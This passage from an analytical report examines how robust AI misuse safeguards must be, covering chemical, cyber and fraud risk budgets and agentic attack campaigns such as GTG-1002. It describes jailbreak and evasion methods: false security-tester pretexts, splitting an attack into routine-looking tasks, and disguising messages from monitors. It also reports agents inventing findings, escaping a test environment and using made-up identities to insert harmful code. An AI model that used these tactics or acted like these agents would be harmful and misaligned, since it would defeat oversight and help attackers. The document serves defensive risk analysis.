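Because a chemical weapon doesn't reproduce, the number of victims depends on how much of the chemical the attacker makes and how well they deliver it. An attack on twice as many people needs roughly twice the material. Even with trained chemists and a large budget, Aum Shinrikyo killed only 13 people in the Tokyo subway.

The risk model's invented example illustrates how much this lowers the robustness required. Its safeguards had to take about 97 days to evade, and its risk limit still allowed 500 expected deaths a year, assuming 10,000 deaths per success.

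If a chemical attack killed 100 people instead, 500 deaths would correspond to five attacks a year. Without safeguards, the model would add only 0.57 attacks a year, so by this measure it wouldn't need safeguards. Almost nobody would accept that, because a chemical attack every two years would cause widespread fear and disruption as well as deaths. But a developer might reasonably tolerate a higher rate than for biology. If it allowed 0.2 successful chemical attacks a year, or one every five years, the required delay would be about 47 days, roughly half the biological figure.

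Other features of chemistry raise the required level of robustness again. If chemistry is more like following a recipe, as Danzig argued, a chemical attacker may need fewer answers and less troubleshooting, which makes a short-lived jailbreak more useful. Forty-seven days over ten answers is almost five days per answer, compared with about two and a half for 97 days over 40 answers.

The approach therefore carries over from biology to chemistry, including its focus on novices, universal jailbreaks and early detection. The total effort needed to evade safeguards can probably be lower for chemistry, but the effort needed per answer might not be. Developers mostly treat the two together, as Anthropic does in its CB thresholds. This is simpler to run and errs on the side of safety, but chemists may face more refusals than chemical risk alone would justify.

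### A budget of 100,000 cyber queries

Cybercrime differs from biological and chemical misuse because thousands of people already do it for a living. In their 2024 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that unless models are massively superhuman at hacking, they mainly add to the harm by making this labour cheaper. They estimate that a developer might only need to limit harmful queries to 100,000 to keep the damage below $100 million. In biology, they think even hundreds could be unacceptable.

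The estimate implies an average of $1,000 in damage per query. This figure is given without a derivation, but it isn't absurd. If an attack takes 100 queries, which fits OpenAI's range of dozens to hundreds of turns, 100,000 queries would allow 1,000 attacks that do $100,000 of damage each.

A budget of this size also makes misuse much easier to measure. Suppose a model receives a billion queries a year. If 100,000 of them are harmful, a random sample of 100,000 queries would contain about ten harmful ones, enough for a rough estimate of the total. The same sample would almost certainly miss three biological attackers who each send 100 queries, because only about one sample in 33 would contain any of their queries.

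Redwood Research's plan uses this difference. For cyber, the developer estimates the total damage from a sample of queries and requires identity checks if the estimate passes some threshold. Human reviewers might read only the most suspicious 0.01% of queries, a tenth of the share in the essay's biology example. The plan is much stricter for biology, where the developer removes the subject from the main model's training data and offers a separate biology model, at perhaps five times the price, to people who have proved their identity. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt that a developer could separate out hacking in the same way, and a general model that can't write or fix software would be much less useful.

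### When one output is enough

The 100,000-query estimate assumes that no single answer does much damage. That was reasonable in 2024 but is less so now that models such as Mythos Preview can find severe flaws in widely used software.

Suppose ordinary harmful queries still cause $1,000 of damage each, but a few also reveal a flaw that leads to a very expensive attack. The numbers below are invented.

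| Chance that a query reveals such a flaw | Damage from the resulting attack | Queries before expected damage reaches $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | about 9,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 billion | about 990 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | about 100 |

In the last row, the budget falls to the 100 queries that Greenblatt and Shlegeris used in their biology example. The average in the third row is also misleading, because after 990 queries there is a 99% chance that the damage is only about $1 million and a 1% chance that it is over $10 billion.

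The table probably overstates the danger in one respect, because an attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it before somebody fixes it. Defenders can also use the same models to look for flaws. If they get a model four months before the public does, as happened with Mythos, they may already have fixed many of the flaws that an attacker would find first.

The original estimate therefore still seems reasonable for routine hacking, where a model saves criminals time on work they could do anyway, but it is far too generous for a model that can find serious flaws nobody else has found.

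### Four categories of cyber request

If a developer blocked every request about hacking, defenders would lose a lot of help. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
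| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, studying logs after an attack | Allow, and treat any blocks as mistakes |

The prohibited activities help attackers much more than defenders, but some also have legitimate uses. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals regularly practise evading defences and copying data out of a network, but it blocks requests for help with these techniques because they are so common in real attacks.

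The high-risk category is the hardest to police. A company may hire someone to break into its own network and report how they did it. That person asks for the same things a criminal would, but has the company's permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation usually can't verify that permission. If 99 out of 100 such requests came from professionals, blocking all of them would reject 99 legitimate requests to stop one from an attacker.

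Blocking defenders can also make attacks easier, because flaws that nobody finds don't get fixed. Anthropic cites a long-standing view among security experts that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. But attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a public report or a patch, which is one reason Anthropic lets Fable 5 find many flaws but blocks it from automatically writing exploits for them.

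Stricter safeguards don't always reduce risk in cyber. If a stricter classifier delays a thousand attacks by a day but leaves a widely used program unpatched for a month, it may do more harm than good. Vetted access works better for high-risk requests because the developer knows who is asking. For routine requests, a developer probably does better to let some misuse through and monitor how much there is.

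### Estimating cyber losses

To decide how much misuse to let through, a developer needs to know how much damage it does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes an attempt by SaferAI and other organisations to estimate this for nine types of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. In each case, expected annual losses are:

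number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step, because an attacker has to complete every necessary one. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had AI models that could solve progressively harder hacking problems. Because the factors are multiplied, expected losses would be about five times as high if AI raised each of the four by 50%.

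The team estimated that the best models of 2025 increased losses in seven of the nine scenarios. No single one of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. A developer that measured only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed would therefore miss much of the effect, because models also led to more attackers, more attempts and larger losses per attack.

Estimates of harm are very uncertain. Nine cybersecurity experts and Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, estimated the increase in losses from ransomware attacks on small businesses. The human experts predicted a much larger increase, in places more than ten times as large. If a developer's limit on losses is $100 million and the lower estimate implies that attackers could send 100,000 harmful queries before reaching it, an estimate ten times as high would allow only 10,000.

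Claude's estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. Those quantities are also hard to check, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often don't report attacks.

For the other eight scenarios, the team had only Claude's estimates, which one human expert reviewed. In two of these, the best models of 2025 appeared to reduce losses. The team thinks this was partly because Claude predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because its ranges were too narrow to include some of the worst outcomes. The team warns against using its exact numbers to make decisions. The warning seems right and applies equally to Anterola and colleagues' figure of $67 billion a year, which relies on similar guesses.

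The 100,000-query budget and these models could also understate the risk of rare disasters. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that attacks can spread between connected systems. Common methods for estimating cyber risk often treat losses as independent and extreme losses as very unlikely, so they can underestimate the damage when one flaw affects thousands of companies at once.

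### Fraud

Fraud is the clearest case of harm that accumulates. A fraudster doesn't need a universal jailbreak, because one good email, with small changes, can work on thousands of people. The email may also look harmless, since a request to pay an invoice is dangerous only if the invoice is fake. A developer that tried to prevent every scam would have to block a lot of ordinary business writing.

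People also commit large frauds without AI. The phishing scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* involves an amateur who has up to $1,000 and a few days to spend and redirects a company's payment to their own account. The paper's examples include a California couple who diverted $2.8 million and a man who diverted $470,000 by impersonating a construction worker. Both cases were public by 2022, before chatbots were widely available.

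Of the nine scenarios, this one had the largest estimated increase in losses from 2025 models. The simulated experts' rationale was that these models can already research victims and write personalised emails. That is plausible, but the estimate is weak evidence because the team had no suitable test of persuasion and relied on benchmarks of hacking ability.

How much fraud a model enables, and at what cost to the fraudster, is a more useful question than whether anyone can get past its safeguards. Suppose a scammer sends 10,000 tailored messages a month, and one in 5,000 brings in $2,000. The scam earns $4,000 a month, so it is profitable only if each message costs less than 40 cents. Renting an altered model for €100 a month costs about one cent per message. Stronger safeguards on a leading model wouldn't stop this scammer, who could rent the weaker, altered model instead.

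If the leading model wrote messages that worked twice as often, a jailbreak would be worth another $4,000 a month to the scammer. If finding one cost $14,200, FAR.AI's minimum for the two strongest models it tested, the scammer would need almost four months to recover the money. They would lose about $10,000 if the jailbreak were patched within the first month. But if ten scammers shared the jailbreak, each would pay $1,420 and make a profit in the first month.

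Fast patching and account bans can therefore prevent a lot of fraud, even if new jailbreaks keep appearing. The developer can also learn from its mistakes, because banks and victims report many of the losses and no single loss is a catastrophe. Safeguards that halve the number of successful scams roughly halve the harm, and there is no particular threshold at which they become good enough.

### When fraud could be catastrophic

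About 425,000 frauds the size of the $470,000 one would add up to $200 billion, the scale of loss that OpenAI counts as severe. Cybercrime as a whole may already cost that much each year, but the losses are spread over many victims and much of the crime would happen without AI. Ordinary fraud therefore falls outside OpenAI's framework, which covers only immediate or irreparable harms that depend on frontier AI.

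Fraud could be catastrophic if it grew faster than banks could respond. For example, a new model might let criminals imitate people's relatives or employers so well that losses rose tenfold within a few weeks. Banks might then have to suspend many electronic payments, and the disruption could cost more than the thefts. This scenario is speculative, and there would probably be some warning, because criminals would need time to adopt the model and find ways to collect the money.

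A more realistic route is for deception to enable a different kind of attack. If someone tricks a power company employee into installing malware, the danger comes from what the attacker can then do to the power supply. Anthropic's categories roughly separate such attacks from ordinary fraud. Phishing that delivers malware is a prohibited use, while scams with no malware or other connection to hacking fall outside the cyber classifiers. A developer can reasonably apply its cyber standard to phishing that delivers malware and treat ordinary scams as a problem of volume.

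## Agents that carry out attacks, and models that only inform

Suppose the bakery gives its chatbot control of a mixer, an oven and an account with a flour supplier. A rival who tricks the chatbot can now have it make the cake, whereas before they would have got only a recipe and still had to do the baking themselves.

Older chatbots are informing models, which give answers and leave the work to a person. Newer ones are agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to pursue a goal over many steps. The same model can be either, depending on the software connected to it.

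| What changes | Informing model | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Skill the attacker must supply | Understanding the answers and acting on them | Choosing a goal, setting up the agent and checking its results |
| Time from bypass to harm | As long as the attacker's own work takes | Sometimes hours |
| Attacks one person can run at once | One or a few | Possibly dozens |
| A patch that arrives after three days | Can interrupt a long project | May come after the harm |

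Agents differ most from models that only inform when the work happens entirely on computers, so most of the evidence concerns hacking. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes an intrusion in which criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic expected many jailbreak repairs to take one to ten days, which is fast compared with months of laboratory work but too slow to have helped this company. To stop agents, a developer has to rely more on blocking requests during the attack.

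### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed attackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

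Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, exploiting them, moving through networks and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator worked for two to ten minutes.

If an operator spends ten minutes on every four hours of the agent's work, they could in principle supervise 24 operations at once. The 80% to 90% estimate suggests a smaller gain, because someone who still does 10% to 20% of the work can run only five to ten times as many operations as before. In both cases the operator's time limits the number of operations, so raising the model's share from 90% to 99% would let each operator run ten times as many as at 90%.

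Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle is probably modest for a professional team, which can test a password by trying to log in.

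Anthropic investigated for ten days after it detected the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the attackers had been active. The bans couldn't undo the successful intrusions, and the group had apparently passed its access to some networks to other teams. This account comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which could see only what the attackers did with Claude.

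### One deception and thousands of actions

The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Their software then gave it tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, so they didn't need a new jailbreak for every step. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second.

This means that even a bypass that is hard to develop adds little work per action. If a deception takes 50 hours to develop and covers 5,000 actions, that averages 36 seconds of work per action. OpenAI's argument that jailbreaking takes a great deal of effort over a long cyberattack assumes that each turn needs its own jailbreak, which wasn't true here.

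On the other hand, every action gives the developer another chance to notice the attack, and Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. A monitor with a one-in-1,000 chance of catching each action would catch an agent that takes 5,000 actions about 99% of the time. But at two actions per second, the agent would finish in about 42 minutes. An alarm that someone reads the next morning may help the victims recover but won't stop the attack.

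The agent also has to stay jailbroken and competent for the whole run. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured how nine models' reliability fell as tasks got longer, and projected 24% reliability on 100-step tasks. If a jailbroken agent also had a 0.5% chance at each step of recognising the attack and refusing, it would get through 100 steps without refusing about 61% of the time, and its overall chance of success would be about 15%.

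That would discourage an attacker who has only one try at one particular network, but an attacker with 30 possible targets would expect to get into about four. Unreliable agents are therefore much better suited to crime and broad espionage, where any of several victims will do, than to an attack that depends on a single long operation.

### Later campaigns

In its 2026 report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic says that the way GTG-1002 worked has since spread to every type of attacker it investigated.

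| Operation | Who ran it | Scale | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 | Managed groups of agents and built custom tools |
| GTG-50014 | Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | In one case, access tokens for over 40 companies in 34 hours | Did nearly all the work in that case |
| GTG-10007 | A Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 targets | Searched continuously for unknown software flaws |
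| GTG-20006 | Russian-linked spies | More than 20 targets | Automated much of the operation, including changes to malware that security products had detected |

The hacktivist got into a third of the targets, a higher share than GTG-1002's handful out of 30. But the hacktivist mainly attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks, which are probably easier to break into than large technology companies, so the higher share doesn't mean that one person with an agent now outperforms a state. Still, one person would have found it hard to attack 42 organisations without a lot of automation.

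Anthropic warns against treating a model's autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases. A closely supervised model can do as much damage to one victim as an autonomous agent can. Autonomy mainly increases the number of victims and reduces the effort needed to reach each one. These cases are the most notable ones Anthropic found, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

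In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Most attackers still used Claude mainly to prepare, and only 6.5% of the accounts used it to move through a network after breaking in.

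Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the risk score. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many hacking techniques. It differed in having software that linked those techniques into one largely automatic operation. Building such software takes skill, but people can now download similar systems for free. According to the FBI, one called ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once (ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reproduces the warning).

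In November 2026, Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers fully automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) identifies the attackers only as Russian speakers. Their system examined newly released security patches, worked out which flaws they fixed, and attacked websites that might not have installed them yet. Installing updates promptly is therefore a good defence, although organisations have less time to do so.

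Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that, according to Google, current attack agents "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Google expects them to become stealthier. Attackers can also do a lot before anyone responds. In one case the article describes, attackers with leaked credentials made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before they lost access.

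Google's example also shows why it is hard to tell how much jailbreak robustness would have helped. The system used several frontier models, but it also used models running on the attackers' own computers, where no developer can monitor them. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes another case, in which researchers found 44 AI agents that had probed at least 19 organisations, most of them in Japan. The researchers couldn't identify the models, which may have had no safeguards to jailbreak.

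This problem affects most of the public record. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists 289 attacks since 2023 with confirmed or credibly suspected use of AI. Only 119 entries name a model. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025, and 79 of the 177 from 2026 up to mid-November. The trend is probably real, but the database includes only published cases, and interest in such attacks has also grown.

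The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the country's first five officially confirmed attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and victims are more likely to notice and investigate an attack that works.

### Whether jailbroken agents stay capable

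*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the standard early test of agent misuse, consists of 110 harmful tasks that each require two to eight tools. A simple jailbreak designed for chatbots raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 13.5% to 68.7%. On the tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken model scored 81.9%, almost the same as its 82% on similar harmless tasks.

The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the agent's ability, but the tasks were fairly easy and the tools were simulated. Andriushchenko and colleagues say the benchmark measures only basic skills, so it was weak evidence about long attacks even in 2024.

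Later tests were more realistic, and many agents carried out harmful tasks without a jailbreak. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), even GPT-5, which had the lowest success rate, completed almost half of the malicious tasks. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested phone agents on live apps but intercepted the final harmful action. Four of the five agents completed at least 78% of the tasks and almost never refused. Fraud was among the easiest kinds of misuse because it often consists of ordinary steps such as sending messages.

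Evidence on long tasks is more mixed. The most direct evidence is a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, in which jailbreaks lowered an agent's score by about 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. Some of the jailbreaks disguise the conversation so that monitors can't read it. When Zhu and colleagues used these unchanged, the agent interpreted the disguised request correctly but did the rest of the work in plain language, where a monitor could easily have caught it.

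They then adapted the jailbreaks to keep the agent's work disguised, but on average between about a quarter and three quarters of its messages remained readable. An attacker using this kind of jailbreak would therefore have a less capable agent and risk detection. The four jailbreaks that used no disguise also reduced the agent's score by more than a tenth. AISI had similar difficulty getting its Fable 5 jailbreak to work reliably on long tasks.

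This is somewhat reassuring, but other ways of deceiving an agent may hinder the attacker less. GTG-1002's false story had an advantage over a disguise because Claude could work openly on a job presented as legitimate.

Some of the protection comes from agents' weakness on long tasks rather than from safeguards. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, found that models built for very long inputs lost more than half of their performance on both harmful and harmless tasks once the input reached 100,000 tokens. The models' refusals also changed unpredictably, so a long run may make an agent more or less likely to refuse. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found that agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models often broke down on long tasks whose steps depend on each other.

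Developers shouldn't count on this weakness to last. GPT-6 Astra completed every uninterrupted run of AISI's hardest simulated network attack, which suggests the best agents can already stay competent through at least some long operations.

### What single-question tests miss

A common way to test safeguards is to ask a model openly harmful questions and count how many it answers. Most of GTG-1002's tasks would have looked harmless in such a test. A model could refuse every question about breaking into a government network and still carry out the break-in if given it as a series of routine tasks.

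*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) divided each of 199 harmful programming goals into three ordinary-looking assignments that together would leave a security flaw in a piece of software. Nine coding agents produced a working flaw in 53% to 86% of cases and refused twice in total. The result shows that harmful outcomes can be common even when harmful answers are rare, though a real campaign involves thousands of actions, far more than the three assignments tested here.

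Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *AgentLAB* that defences designed for single exchanges don't reliably stop attacks that unfold over many steps. Some of their tests involve outsiders manipulating somebody else's agent, so those tests are less relevant to users who misuse their own agents.

A better test would give a red team a complete harmful project and measure how much of it the agent finishes before the developer cuts off access. The measurement should include work done after the developer's monitors raise an alarm, because an agent can do a lot between an alarm and a ban. This test would also be fairer to developers, because a jailbreak that gets one alarming answer counts as a success on a single-question test, even though it might fail on the third step of a real attack.

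### Agents that broke out of developers' tests

Several of the most widely reported agent incidents of 2026 involved no outside attacker. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and got into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that in November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident, accusing it of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

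AISI also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by agents in its own cyber tests. These occurred in ten of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes one agent that tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project, using made-up identities to win the maintainer's approval. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

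AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it said the set-up didn't reflect commercial use. Like results from a helpful-only model, its results show what an attacker might gain from a complete bypass, but not how hard it would be to find one. The Hugging Face incident is mainly evidence about how well OpenAI contained its own agents, since nobody had to jailbreak a public product.

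The incidents are relevant to misuse because AISI's agents took harmful steps that nobody had asked for, and a classifier that reads only the user's instructions could miss such steps. The developer also has to check what the agent does with its tools. An attacker might cause more damage than they intended, for instance if malicious code meant for one company spread to others.

### Where agents could matter for biology

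An agent could help with biological work by ordering materials, running automated laboratory equipment, or using software that designs proteins and genetic sequences, but it can't grow cells or handle a virus with a web browser.

Parts of this exist, including the Shanghai laboratory run by AI agents and the design tools that produced genetic sequences some DNA screening missed. There is less evidence that agents can order materials. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* describes a research test of a phone agent, and the test involved poison rather than a disease.

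It is still conjecture that a jailbroken agent could combine these abilities and take a novice from an idea to a working biological weapon. The novice would need access to an automated laboratory like the one in Shanghai. DNA suppliers can also check their customers, and a laboratory's owner can ask what an experiment is for. People outside the AI company run these checks, so even a perfect jailbreak would leave them in place, although an agent might help an attacker forge a convincing identity or research plan.

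Most novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at the physical work. If automated laboratories became cheap and easy to rent, machines could do that work for them. A jailbreak that helps a novice only a little today might then help a lot, even if the model hadn't improved.

Agents would probably speed up a biological attack much less than a cyberattack, though. An agent can place an order in seconds, but delivery still takes days and cells still need time to grow. A developer that detects the misuse in the first week might therefore still have time to stop the project.
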